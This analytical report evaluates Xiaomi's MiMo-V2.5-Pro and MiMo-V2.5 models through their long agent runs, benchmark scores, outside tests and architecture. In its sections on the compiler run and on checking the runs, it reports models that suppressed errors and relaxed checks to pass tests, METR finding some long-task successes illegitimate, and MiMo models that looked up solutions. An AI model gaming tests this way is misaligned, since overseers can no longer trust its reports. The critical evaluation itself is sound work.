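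The recovery is good evidence that the model could still repair its own work after hundreds of steps. But if it could see which tests had failed, the repair was easier than finding a fault no test had caught.

It isn't clear what Xiaomi means by "hidden" tests. The model may have had no access to them, or it may have seen its scores but not the test programs. Xiaomi gives mid-run scores out of 233 and describes the model diagnosing the two failures, which suggests the model saw at least some results. If so, the model used the tests to guide its work as well as being graded on them.

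Mengchu Zhang claims in *From Thinking to Doing*, the abstract of a July 2026 Xiaomi talk, that the compiler and the editor both passed "all tests on first submission". For the compiler, this fits the earlier account only if "submission" means handing in the finished program.

### How hard was the compiler task?

Xiaomi compares the model's 4.3 hours with the several weeks a Peking University student typically needs, but students spend only part of that time on the course. csdiy.wiki lists the course at 60 hours, which would make the model about 14 times as fast as a student. Counting four full calendar weeks instead would make it more than 150 times as fast. An experienced compiler engineer would probably need much less than 60 hours, since students are still learning the subject.

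Finished solutions are also easy to find. The tutorial, its tools and its test scripts are free online, and the course's GitHub page, PKU Compiler Course, lists 22 public repositories. Ecosyste.ms' *Kira (Rust version)* describes the course's own example compiler, which is written in Rust, the language Xiaomi required, and translates SysY into both Koopa IR and RISC-V. The Koopa IR documentation on docs.rs links to this compiler. People who have tried the project have also published their solutions, including sxrzh in *SysY*.

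V2.5-Pro probably saw some of this code in training. Xiaomi does not say whether the model had internet access during the run. If it did, it could also have looked up a solution, as MiMo models did in some of Xiaomi's early training experiments. The first score of 59% suggests that the model did not simply reproduce a finished compiler from memory, but knowing what one looks like would have made the planning much easier.

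The tests also show little about the quality of the code. According to csdiy.wiki, the course's test programs check only whether the compiler's output is correct and leave the compiler's design to the student. In *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi writes that tests can miss required behaviour and cannot distinguish a good implementation from a poor one that also passes. Xiaomi found in its audits that models increasingly suppressed errors and relaxed checks when training rewarded passing tests without also grading the code. Outsiders would need the code to check whether V2.5-Pro's compiler has any of these faults.

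### The video editor

The editor has a timeline with several tracks, and users can trim clips, fade between them, mix audio and export the result. Xiaomi quotes one of the "few simple instructions" behind it, "Build a video editor web application", but the release page calls the editor a desktop app. Both could be true, because developers often package web applications to run on the desktop.

The video editor is weaker evidence than the compiler because Xiaomi published no test score for it. Zhang's abstract is the only one of Xiaomi's accounts that mentions tests, and it does not describe them. A demonstration video can show that the main features work, but not whether the editor can handle damaged files, an hour of footage or a failed export.

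On a later product page, Xiaomi says the run had "zero human intervention". But the release page mentions "a few simple prompts", so a person may have sent further instructions during the run. If so, the run was several long requests rather than one, which matters for a claim about how long the model can work alone.

### The voltage regulator

The third task was to design a low-dropout regulator, a circuit that supplies a steady voltage even when its input is only slightly higher than its output. Xiaomi specified a type called a flipped voltage follower and a 180-nanometre manufacturing process from the chip maker TSMC. The model had to choose the size of the main transistor, the bias voltages and the values of the components that keep the circuit stable.

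The design had to meet six specifications at once:

- Phase margin measures how far the circuit is from oscillating.
- Line regulation measures how much the output changes when the input voltage changes.
- Load regulation measures how much the output changes when the device draws more current.
- Quiescent current is the current that the regulator itself uses.
- Power-supply rejection measures how well the circuit blocks ripples in its input.
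- Transient response measures how quickly the output settles after a sudden change.

These goals conflict. A larger transistor can supply more current, for example, but is slower to control, which can make the circuit less stable.

Xiaomi connected the model to ngspice, an open-source circuit simulator, with Claude Code as the harness. The model ran a simulation, read the waveforms, changed the design and tried again. After about an hour, the design met all six specifications, and four of the measurements were about ten times better than in the model's first attempt.

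This is decent evidence that the model can use measurements to improve a design, because a circuit is less likely to pass a simulator test by accident than a demonstration watched by a person. But a circuit that is ten times better than a poor first attempt can still be ordinary, and Xiaomi gives no human design for comparison. It also mentions no checks for temperature or manufacturing variation, which a circuit needs to pass before anyone builds it.

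Xiaomi's later product page describes a different task, a complete digital chip flow that improved area, power, timing and yield tenfold. The product page is probably wrong, because the release page is more specific and names the tools. Ngspice cannot carry out a digital chip flow, and the regulator is an analog circuit. The product page also describes the compiler course's undergraduates as graduate students.

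### Where the time went

The two coding runs made calls at almost the same rate. The compiler run made 672 in 4.3 hours, or one every 23 seconds, and the editor run made 1,868 in 11.5 hours, or one every 22 seconds.

The model spent little of its time writing the final code. The editor has 8,192 lines, or 4.4 per tool call. At 10 tokens a line, that would be about 82,000 tokens, which a server generating 50 tokens per second would produce in 27 minutes, or 4% of the run. The model spent the rest reading files, thinking, writing code it later replaced and waiting for programs to finish.

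Xiaomi has published no token counts, so it's hard to tell how much of the time between calls the model spent generating text and how much it spent waiting. At 50 tokens per second, it could have written at most about 1,150 tokens between calls. If it wrote only 214, the median per step in Zhu and colleagues' study of coding agents, generation would have taken about 4 seconds, leaving most of the interval for tools and delays. If it reasoned at length between calls, generation would have taken up most of the interval instead.

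The running times therefore depend on the server and the tools as well as the model. A server that generated text twice as fast would have shortened both runs without making the model more capable.

### What Xiaomi means by "harness awareness"

Xiaomi writes that V2.5-Pro showed a remarkable "harness awareness" in these runs, meaning that the model made good use of its harness's tools, managed its memory and influenced what went into its context. A coding agent might, for example, save its plan to a file, search a long log for errors instead of reading all of it, or summarise finished work before the context window fills up.

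These skills would have mattered most in the editor run. Zhu and colleagues measured about 1,700 tokens per step. At that rate, the compiler's 672 calls would total 1.1 million tokens and the editor's 1,868 calls would total 3.2 million, about three times what V2.5-Pro can take in at once. Unless the editor run's steps were much shorter, the model or the harness must have removed or condensed earlier text.

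Xiaomi gives no examples from the runs and no measurement of the skill. It names the harness only for the circuit run, so it's also unclear how much of the memory management came from the model and how much from the software.

Xiaomi's work on the next generation suggests that a model can learn such skills, but they may not fully carry over to other software. In *MiMo-V2.6*, the company warns that training in a single harness can tie a model's strategies to that harness. It trained V2.6 with four small harnesses and tested it in three others, including Claude Code. The average success rate in those three rose from about 50% to 66%.

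### Has anyone checked the runs?

Xiaomi does not appear to have published the compiler, the editor, the circuit files or the run logs, and no outside group appears to have repeated any of the runs. The Decoder described all three in its article on the release but attributed the figures to Xiaomi and reported no test of its own.

Xiaomi also hasn't disclosed how many attempts it made. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. One perfect run shows that the model can do the task, but a developer deciding whether to leave it working overnight needs to know how often it fails.

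Logs matter even when every test passes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate.

The compiler run would be the easiest to repeat, because the weights and most of the course materials are public. A good test would be to run the model many times without internet access, with some of SysY's rules changed so that memorised solutions would no longer work.

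At the public test, Xiaomi promised that the model could sustain "nearly a thousand rounds" of tool calls. It promised more than a thousand on the release page and refers to "thousands" on the model card. The longest published run had 1,868 tool calls.

### How long a task can the leading models finish?

An agent's running time is a poor measure of its ability, since a slow agent can spend hours on an easy job. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR runs each task six times and checks the results for reward hacking.

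A model's success on one task is weak evidence that it will succeed on others of the same length. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's list of measured models up to May 2026 includes no MiMo model. Metavert gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Xiaomi's main comparison for V2.5-Pro. The compiler course's 60 hours aren't directly comparable, because they are a student's hours and METR mostly times professionals. The project also comes in well-defined steps with automatic tests, which suits current models. By METR's measure, the task was probably much shorter than 60 hours.

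By November 2026 the leading models could do much more. That month METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks they could finish was doubling every 3.6 months.

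Models were weaker at work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

Everyday work can also be harder than benchmark tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates from data published by OpenAI and Google that their models reached 80% success only on internal tasks of about 16 and 9 minutes, respectively. The 80% threshold is stricter than METR's 50%, which explains part of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from unclear instructions and goals that are hard to test. Of Xiaomi's three tasks, the video editor is the closest to that kind of work and the only one without a published measure of success.

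## How the model scored, by Xiaomi's tests and by others'

In Xiaomi's tests, V2.5-Pro scored close to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on programming and agent work. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis found that it was one of the best open-weight models but far behind the best closed models on the hardest tasks. That gap has grown since, as testers have moved to harder tests.

### Xiaomi's results

The Decoder reported most of the scores Xiaomi published at launch. The rivals' scores on SWE-bench Pro come from Effloow Lab's *Why MiMo-V2.5-Pro Changes the Open-Source Coding Agent Equation*, which collected them from Xiaomi's charts and press coverage. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the closed models on *Claw-Eval*, and Artificial Analysis rated GPT-5.4 on GDPval-AA in March. GDPval-AA scores are Elo ratings, and all others are percentages.

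| Test | What it measures | V2.5-Pro | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real bugs in open-source software | 78.9 | MiMo-V2-Flash 73.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Larger and harder changes to software projects | 57.2 | GPT-5.4 57.7, Claude Opus 4.6 53.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Technical tasks on a command line | 68.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 slightly lower |
| MiMo Coding Bench | Xiaomi's in-house mix of coding, planning and code review | 73.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 77.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.8 |
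| Claw-Eval | Office tasks and consultations, done right three times out of three | 63.8 | Claude Opus 4.6 70.4, GPT-5.4 60.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro 57.8, Kimi K2.6 about level with V2.5-Pro |
| GDPval-AA | Realistic office work, judged by comparing two models' results | 1,581 | GPT-5.4 1,667 |
| τ³-bench | Customer service with tools and company rules | 72.9 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions in many subjects | 48.0 | GPT-5.4 58.7 |

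V2.5-Pro does best in coding, where it is within a few points of Opus 4.6 on every test with scores for both. It is furthest behind on Humanity's Last Exam, which depends more on knowledge.

The GDPval-AA rating is probably the most trustworthy number in the table, because Artificial Analysis runs the test and uses the same procedure for every model. V2-Pro was rated 1,426 in March, so V2.5-Pro should beat its predecessor in about 71% of comparisons. GPT-5.4 should beat V2.5-Pro in about 62% of them.

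The SWE-bench scores warrant more caution because Xiaomi has not published a check of V2.5-Pro for reward hacking. MiMo Coding Bench is even harder to assess, since Xiaomi wrote the tasks, ran them and chose which models to compare V2.5-Pro with.

The rival models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were also a generation old by the time the weights came out on 28 April. *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, cites a score for GPT-5.5 and a ranking from 26 April that already included Claude Opus 4.7. Xiaomi's claim to compete "head-on" with the world's top agent models therefore applied to models that their makers had just replaced.

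### The base model

Xiaomi's most direct comparison with DeepSeek uses the companies' base models, before either company had trained its model to be an assistant. These scores come from Xiaomi's model card.

| Test | V2.5-Pro base | DeepSeek-V4-Pro base | Kimi K2 base |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 89.4 | 90.1 | 87.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 68.5 | 73.5 | 69.2 |
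| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 81.3 | 85.6 | 85.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.6 | 92.6 | 92.1 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 86.2 | 64.5 | 70.2 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (harder competition mathematics) | 37.3 | – | 31.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming problems) | 39.6 | – | 26.3 |
| HumanEval+ (writing short functions) | 75.6 | – | 84.8 |

The base model is strong in mathematics and weaker in factual knowledge, but its 99.6 on GSM8K looks suspiciously high. A base model rarely gets almost every question right, and the larger DeepSeek model missed about one in 14. V2.5-Pro's lead over Kimi K2 also shrinks from 16 points on MATH to under 6 on the AIME problems. Xiaomi probably trained on a lot of material resembling GSM8K and MATH, and may have accidentally included some of the test questions. Outsiders cannot check this without the training text.

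The list of results on the download page mixes scores from the base and finished versions of the model. The SWE-bench scores are for the finished model, while the 66.7 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and the 68.5 on MMLU-Pro are for the base model. Vals AI, a company that tests language models, scored the finished model at 82.6% on GPQA Diamond and 84.6% on MMLU-Pro.

### Who runs Claw-Eval?

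Xiaomi featured Claw-Eval prominently in the launch, and The Decoder called it the company's own benchmark, which seems to be a mistake. Ye and colleagues list affiliations only at Peking University and the University of Hong Kong, acknowledge Chinese public research funding, and have published the tasks and grading software. Their paper covers 14 models, including V2-Pro but not V2.5-Pro, so the V2.5-Pro score comes from Xiaomi's own run of the test.

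Each task runs in an isolated environment with simulated services, such as email or a calendar. The software records the model's tool calls, the services' own logs and the files left at the end, and then computes a score:

$$\text{score} = s_{\text{safety}} \times (\alpha\, s_{\text{completion}} + \beta\, s_{\text{robustness}}), \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

Completion measures how much of the task the model finished, and robustness measures whether it recovered when a tool failed. If the model does something the task forbids, the safety term is zero and so is the whole score. A run passes if it scores above 0.75. Claude Opus 4.6 and another language model grade the parts that require judgment, such as the quality of advice.

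The full benchmark has 300 tasks, but 101 involve images or video, which leaves 199 for text-only models. Xiaomi's 63.8% matches a score of 127 out of 199, so Xiaomi very likely used the same set as Ye and colleagues. V2.5-Pro would then have passed 12 more tasks than V2-Pro and 7 more than GPT-5.4, but 13 fewer than Opus 4.6. A seven-task lead is too small to rank V2.5-Pro above GPT-5.4 with much confidence.

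### What Pass^3 measures

Pass^3 is the share of tasks a model passes in all three attempts, while Pass@3 is the share it passes at least once. Pass^3 is more useful to someone who wants to leave an agent unattended, because it counts a task as failed if the model gets it wrong even once.

If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that passes one attempt with probability $p$ would pass three in a row with probability $p^3$. For a Pass^3 of 64%,

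$$p = \sqrt[3]{0.64} \approx 0.86$$

So Xiaomi's result would mean that the model succeeds about 86% of the time.

The real figure is almost certainly lower, because some tasks are easy for a model and others are too hard. With an 86% chance on every task, the model would pass 99.7% of tasks at least once. The models in the paper fell well short of that. Opus 4.6 passed 70.4% of tasks every time and 82.4% at least once, so it failed 17.6% every time and had mixed results on only 12%. Its average success rate in a single attempt was therefore between 74% and 78%, below the 89% that the cube root gives.

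Xiaomi has not published a Pass@3 score for V2.5-Pro. If that score was between V2-Pro's 76.4% and the 82.9% of the best models in the paper, V2.5-Pro succeeded in between 68% and 77% of single attempts.

A smaller test by the developer suyoumo shows the same pattern in V2.5-Pro itself. On 102 agent tasks in OpenClaw, the model passed 54.8% in a single attempt and 46.5% in all three attempts. If the attempts had been independent, it would have passed only 16% in all three.

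### Does it use fewer tokens?

Xiaomi says V2.5-Pro used about 70,000 tokens per run on Claw-Eval, 40 to 60% fewer than closed models of similar ability. It names GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, which would have used roughly 117,000 to 175,000 by that estimate. Xiaomi also says V2.5-Pro used 42% fewer tokens than Kimi K2.6 at the same score, which would put Kimi at about 121,000.

The count includes all input and output tokens, so it counts the history again every time the agent sends it. As a result, a small difference in the number of steps makes a large difference in the total. Suppose the history grows by 2,000 tokens a step:

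| Steps in a run | Total input tokens |
|---|---|
| 8 | 72,000 |
| 11 | 132,000 |
| 13 | 182,000 |

A model that finishes in 8 steps uses 45% fewer tokens than one that takes 11, and 60% fewer than one that takes 13. V2.5-Pro could therefore have made most of its token saving by taking three to five fewer steps, without writing more concisely. Taking fewer steps also saves time. But most of the tokens saved would be cached input, the cheapest kind, so the bill would fall by a smaller percentage than the token count.

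Models also split text into tokens differently, so equal token counts do not mean equal amounts of text. Opus 4.6 scored 70.4%, which was not quite a comparable level, and some of its extra tokens may have gone into the 13 tasks that V2.5-Pro failed.

Artificial Analysis counts output tokens separately, and V2.5-Pro looks wasteful by that measure. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Terra vs MiMo-V2.5-Pro* reports that V2.5-Pro generated 112 million output tokens to complete the firm's index, or about 30,000 per task, of which 18,000 were for reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra at its low effort setting scored one point higher and generated 11 million. Terra is newer than any model in Xiaomi's comparison, so this does not contradict the original claim, but it suggests that V2.5-Pro's low token use on Claw-Eval came from short runs rather than brief answers.

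### Artificial Analysis in April: joint first among open models

Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), dated 30 April, gave V2.5-Pro 54 points on its index, five more than V2-Pro scored in March. V2.5-Pro tied with Kimi K2.6 as the highest-scoring open-weight model, ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 52.

| Test | V2.5-Pro | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
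|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole index | 54 | 54 | 52 | 60 | 57 |
| Knowledge and hallucination (AA-Omniscience) | +4 | +6 | −10 | +20 | +33 |

Claude Opus 4.7 also scored 57 on the index. The gap of three to six points to the leading closed models was small compared with a year earlier, when the best open model scored 22 and the best closed model about 35.

The index is an average, though, and the gap was much wider on its hardest parts. The three open models scored 34 to 36% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 44% for GPT-5.5 and 45% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, they scored 4 to 12%, while GPT-5.5 scored 27%. On Terminal-Bench Hard, they scored 43 to 46%, compared with 61% for GPT-5.5 and 54% for Gemini.

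Xiaomi's 48.0 on Humanity's Last Exam is well above the 34 to 36% that Artificial Analysis found. Xiaomi probably let the models use tools such as web search, since its figure of 58.7 for GPT-5.4 is also well above the 44% that Artificial Analysis measured for the newer GPT-5.5.

AA-Omniscience rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, so a model gains nothing by guessing. V2.5-Pro scored +4, so it was right only slightly more often than it was wrong. This fits the base model's weak results on factual knowledge and is a reason to give the model access to documents or search instead of relying on what it learned in training.

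### Vals AI and the answers in Chinese

V2.5-Pro did less well on Vals AI's index, which combines different tests from Artificial Analysis'. It entered in sixth place among open-weight models, one place below the smaller MiMo-V2.5. Vals AI attributed the smaller model's lead mainly to a web-development test in which that model could look at screenshots of its own work.

Vals AI tested the model through Xiaomi's own API, with the sampling settings Xiaomi recommends and up to 128,000 tokens of output, so unsuitable settings do not explain the result.

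It also found that both V2.5 models sometimes reasoned in Chinese whatever the language of the request, and occasionally answered in Chinese too. The scores do not show this fault. If only the reasoning is in Chinese, the answer can still be good, but a user who does not read Chinese cannot follow the reasoning. A Chinese answer to an English-speaking customer is a more serious problem. A developer can check the characters in each answer and ask again if they are Chinese, though this takes extra time and tokens.

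Xiaomi does not appear to have explained the fault. One likely cause is reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct result. If a program checks the final number or runs the finished code, the model gets the same reward whatever language it reasons in.

Vals AI saw a related problem on SAGE, a test that asks the model to grade a student's work. V2.5-Pro sometimes ignored that plain instruction in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's text) and solved the exercise itself. Xiaomi had advertised better instruction following and said the model "reliably adheres to subtle requirements embedded in context".

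The model has since dropped to 40th of 45 models in Vals AI's ranking, with a score of 33.84%, give or take 1.17 points. Its best rank on any single test was 40th of 107. Many of the models above it are newer. The tests also seem to have become longer, since the average cost per test rose from $0.09 to $0.16 although Xiaomi had not raised its prices.

### Other outside tests

The largest gap between one of Xiaomi's figures and an outside result is on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Xiaomi reported 68.4% for V2.5-Pro, while Kilo, which makes a coding agent, got 47.6%.

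The harness probably accounts for much of the 21-point difference, because it determines which tools the model has, how much of a command's output it receives and when it has to stop. Time limits and reasoning settings may also have differed. But KiloCode was not an unusual setup, since it was one of the agents Xiaomi had worked with to make its models run well. Xiaomi's score better indicates what the model can do in favourable conditions than what a developer will get from an ordinary tool.

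suyoumo also tested the model in Claude Code in June, on 151 programming tasks. It solved 44 of them (29%) at least once and 25 (17%) in all three attempts, which put it in 12th place. It did best on repairs to large Python applications and on small, well-defined changes to a security scanner. This is one person's test, but the gap between 44 and 25 matters to anyone planning to run the model unsupervised. When it could solve a task at all, it failed at least once in three attempts more than 40% of the time.

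The model did better when people compared answers directly. Arena shows users two models' answers to the same request and asks which is better. AI Productivity's *Xiaomi's mimo-v2.5 Pro Beats Claude Opus 4.5 in Coding, MIT-Licensed* reports that V2.5-Pro reached ninth place on Arena's coding leaderboard, just above Claude Opus 4.5. This is good evidence because developers cannot easily train a model on questions that users have yet to ask. However, the leaderboard did not adjust for how answers were formatted, and users mostly judge what they can see in a short exchange, while long agent tasks expose different weaknesses.

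No government evaluator appears to have published a test of V2.5-Pro.

### Why 54 became 26

Artificial Analysis has revised its index several times since April, and V2.5-Pro's score has fallen by more than half. Each row of the table uses a single version of the index, so scores can be compared across a row but not down a column.

| Version | Main change | V2.5-Pro | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
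| 4.0 (April 2026) | – | 54 | Kimi K2.6 54, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 52, GPT-5.5 60 |
| 4.1 (June) | Harder agent tests with more weight | 42 | Kimi K2.6 43, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 44, GPT-5.5 55 |
| 4.1.1 (August) | Better grading | 43 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45, Claude Opus 5 63 |
| 4.3 (September) | Office projects, long documents and workflow automation | 26 | GLM-5.2 34, Claude Opus 5 51 |

In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced three tests with harder versions. It also dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, because the leading models had become too good at it to be told apart. Three agent tests now made up half of the index: office work (20%), command-line tasks (16%) and customer service at a bank (14%).

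The models had not changed, so V2.5-Pro's drop from 54 to 42 came from the tests. GPT-5.5 lost 5 points, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 8, Kimi K2.6 11 and V2.5-Pro 12, so V2.5-Pro's gap to GPT-5.5 grew from 6 points to 13. The old index had made V2.5-Pro look stronger by including tests on which most good models scored about the same. The result is awkward for Xiaomi, which built the model for agent work, because the new version gave agent work more weight.

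The August revision was minor. According to Artificial Analysis, better grading raised scores slightly, and its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424 vs MiMo-V2.5-Pro* shows V2.5-Pro one point higher, at 43. With reasoning switched off, the model scored 28.

In September, Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond, another test that had become too easy, and added two harder ones. In AA-Briefcase, an agent works through the documents of a business project lasting several weeks. In GDP.pdf, a model answers questions about long professional documents. Artificial Analysis then added AutomationBench, in which the model carries out tasks across several business applications, and switched to a newer version of Terminal-Bench. V2.5-Pro's score fell to 26, or 18 without reasoning.

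Part of this fall may be because V2.5-Pro cannot process images. For GDP.pdf, Artificial Analysis gives models that accept images the text and pictures of the pages, but gives text-only models just the extracted text. This can make a chart or a badly extracted table impossible to read. The effect on the whole index is probably small, because GDP.pdf is only one of ten tests.

Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 vs MiMo-V2.5-Pro* gives GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, 34 points on this version of the index, compared with V2.5-Pro's 26. The eight-point lead is meaningful because both scores come from the same tests. Neither score can be usefully compared with V2.5-Pro's 54 in April, which came from a different version. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka writes in his notes on the index that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the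 models.

Such resets are normal for this index. When version 4.0 arrived, the top score fell from 73 to about 50, according to VentureBeat. Artificial Analysis also rescaled its GDPval-AA ratings in June, setting human performance at 1,000, so V2.5-Pro's launch rating of 1,581 cannot be compared with newer models' ratings.

### Where the model stands now

V2.5-Pro is no longer among the leading open-weight models. It scored 26 on version 4.3 of the index, about half the 53 scored by the overall leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The best open models were GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, followed by GLM-5.3-Flash with 42. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on another family of open models, lists GLM-5.3-Flash at 320 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active. That is less than a third of V2.5-Pro's size, and GLM-5.3-Flash needs far less memory to run.

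By November, Artificial Analysis had marked V2.5-Pro as deprecated and was directing readers to MiMo-V2.6-Pro. It lists no score for V2.5-Pro on the current version of its index, 5.0.1, which consists largely of new or harder tests.

V2.5-Pro's remaining advantage is its low cost. In Artificial Analysis' comparison, it cost an average of $0.05 per task, against $0.96 for GLM-5.2 at maximum effort. That could still make it a reasonable choice for large volumes of simple work where a person or a program checks the results.

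## MiMo-V2.5: the smaller model that also takes images, video and sound

MiMo-V2.5 accepts text, images, video and sound, while V2.5-Pro accepts only text. The smaller model scores slightly below the Pro on most published tests, but it does better at building web applications, possibly because it can look at screenshots of its own work.

In the previous generation, Xiaomi split these abilities between two models. *Xiaomi's new AI model* (heise) describes V2-Pro as the planner and V2-Omni as the model that perceives and acts. Xiaomi claims that V2.5 beats V2-Pro at agent work and V2-Omni at perception. V2.5 answers only in text, according to Baseten, which hosts it. Xiaomi launched separate V2.5 models for generating and transcribing speech.

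### The language backbone

The part of V2.5 that reads and writes text is its language backbone, which has the same design as V2-Flash.

| | MiMo-V2.5 | MiMo-V2.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 310 billion | 1.02 trillion |
| Active parameters | 15 billion | 42 billion |
| Layers | 48 | 70 |
| Sliding-window / global layers | 39 / 9 | 60 / 10 |
| Context window | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens |
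| Training data | 48 trillion tokens | 27 trillion tokens |
| Input | Text, images, video, sound | Text |

Training V2.5 took about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token. That is nearly two-thirds of the Pro's total, although V2.5 is less than a third of the Pro's size.

Xiaomi has not published how the 48 trillion tokens divide between text, images and sound. It lists text pre-training as V2.5's first stage, which suggests that it reused only V2-Flash's design and not its trained weights. But it may have started from those weights, which were trained on 27 trillion tokens of text, and added another 21 trillion.

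The weights take up roughly 310 GB at one byte per parameter. The example setup in Xiaomi's model card uses eight processors, half as many as its example for the Pro. According to the card, Xiaomi corrected two configuration files after the release, and anyone who downloaded the model before the correction should replace them because the old files can make its answers worse.

### How images and sound reach the model

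The backbone represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. An encoder, a separate neural network, turns an image or a recording into similar lists. A small network called a projector then converts these lists into the form the backbone uses. The converted lists join the text in a single sequence, which the backbone's attention layers process together.

V2.5's vision encoder has 729 million parameters in 28 layers. The software resizes the image and cuts it into small patches, and the encoder's attention layers let each patch draw information from others. In four layers, a patch can draw on the whole image. In the other 24, it is limited to at most 64 patches on either side, along the rows in half of these layers and along the columns in the other half. The encoder alternates between groups of four row layers and four column layers, with a whole-image layer after each set of eight.

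The short windows greatly reduce the computation needed for large images. For an image with 1,600 patches, a full layer makes 1,600 × 1,600, or about 2.6 million, comparisons, while a windowed layer makes at most 1,600 × 129, or about 206,000. For a video, the software extracts and encodes a selection of frames.

The audio encoder has 261 million parameters in 24 layers, half of them with a sliding window. Xiaomi started it from the weights of MiMo-Audio-Tokenizer, an earlier model of its own. The company's report on the next generation, *MiMo-V2.6*, describes an encoder based on the same earlier work, so V2.5 probably handles sound in much the same way:

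1. The software converts the recording into a spectrogram, which shows how strong each pitch is at each moment.
2. The encoder reduces this to 25 frames per second.
3. It describes each frame with 20 codes. The first code is a rough match from a fixed list, and each later one corrects some of the error that remains.
4. A second small network combines every four frames into one input for the backbone.

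The backbone therefore receives 6.25 inputs per second of sound. At that rate, an hour of audio takes up 22,500 places in the context window, and the full window could hold about 44 hours. The model may not be able to reason over all of that audio, since the Pro's results on million-token texts are weak.

### What "natively multimodal" means

Xiaomi calls V2.5 a native omnimodal model. The term has no fixed definition, but it usually means the developer trained the whole model on images and sound at scale, instead of adding support for them to a finished text model.

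Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal is an example of adding encoders to an existing text model. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) describes it as Phi-4-Mini, a text model, with two encoders and a set of LoRAs. A LoRA is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour without changing its original weights. This approach takes little compute and preserves the model's ability with text, but it limits how far the model can adapt to the new inputs.

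Some developers also assemble a model from existing parts. *MiniCPM-o 4.5* (2026) describes one with a SigLIP vision encoder, a Whisper audio encoder and a Qwen3-8B language backbone. Xiaomi pre-trained both of V2.5's encoders itself and then trained the model in five stages:

1. The backbone learned from text alone.
2. Xiaomi briefly trained the projectors. A new projector's output is meaningless to the backbone, so this step makes it usable before the main multimodal training.
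3. The model trained on a large amount of text, images and sound.
4. Xiaomi fine-tuned it on examples that included agent work, and extended its context from 32,000 tokens to 256,000 and then 1 million.
5. Reinforcement learning and MOPD improved its perception, reasoning and agent skills.

Like Phi-4 Multimodal, V2.5 is a language model with vision and audio added later, since its first training stage used only text. The main difference is that Xiaomi added them earlier and more extensively. Xiaomi has not published a version with vision added only at the end, so there is no direct evidence of how much the more expensive approach helped.

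### Xiaomi's scores

At launch, Xiaomi claimed that V2.5 matched Gemini 3 Pro on video and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on agent tasks involving images, and was competitive at understanding images and documents. It also said V2.5 approached or beat leading closed models on VideoMME (questions about videos), CharXiv (reading scientific charts) and MMMU-Pro (university-level questions with images).

On Claw-Eval, the test of office tasks and consultations, V2.5 scored 62.3% and the Pro 63.8%. If both ran the same 199 text tasks, V2.5 passed 124 and the Pro 127. The older large model, V2-Pro, passed about 115, which supports Xiaomi's claim that the new small model beats it. Xiaomi also says V2.5 matched the score of a rival model, Muse Spark, with half as many tokens.

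Xiaomi describes V2.5 as "matching MiMo-V2.5-Pro at half the cost" for everyday coding. V2.5 scored slightly lower than the Pro on Xiaomi's in-house test, 71.8% to 73.7%, according to LLM Stats' *MiMo Coding Bench*. The "half the cost" claim is consistent with Xiaomi's subscription at launch, which charged one credit per token for V2.5 and two for the Pro.

### Vibe Code Bench

*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) describes a Vals AI test in which a model must build a complete web application, such as one for finding and reserving parking, from a short description in plain language. The model has up to five hours and can use a terminal, a database and a browser for testing its work.

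Another AI agent then uses the finished application as a customer would, for example by creating an account, publishing a post, commenting on it and signing out. When Vals AI tested the V2.5 models, an application passed such a sequence if at least 90% of the steps worked. Each application's score was the percentage of sequences it passed, and the model's score was the average across its applications.

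V2.5 scored 42.2%, while the much larger Pro scored 34.1%. Vals AI attributes the gap to the Pro's lack of vision. V2.5 can take a screenshot, notice that a page is blank or that a menu covers a button, and fix the problem. The Pro has to work from the code and whatever text the browser returns.

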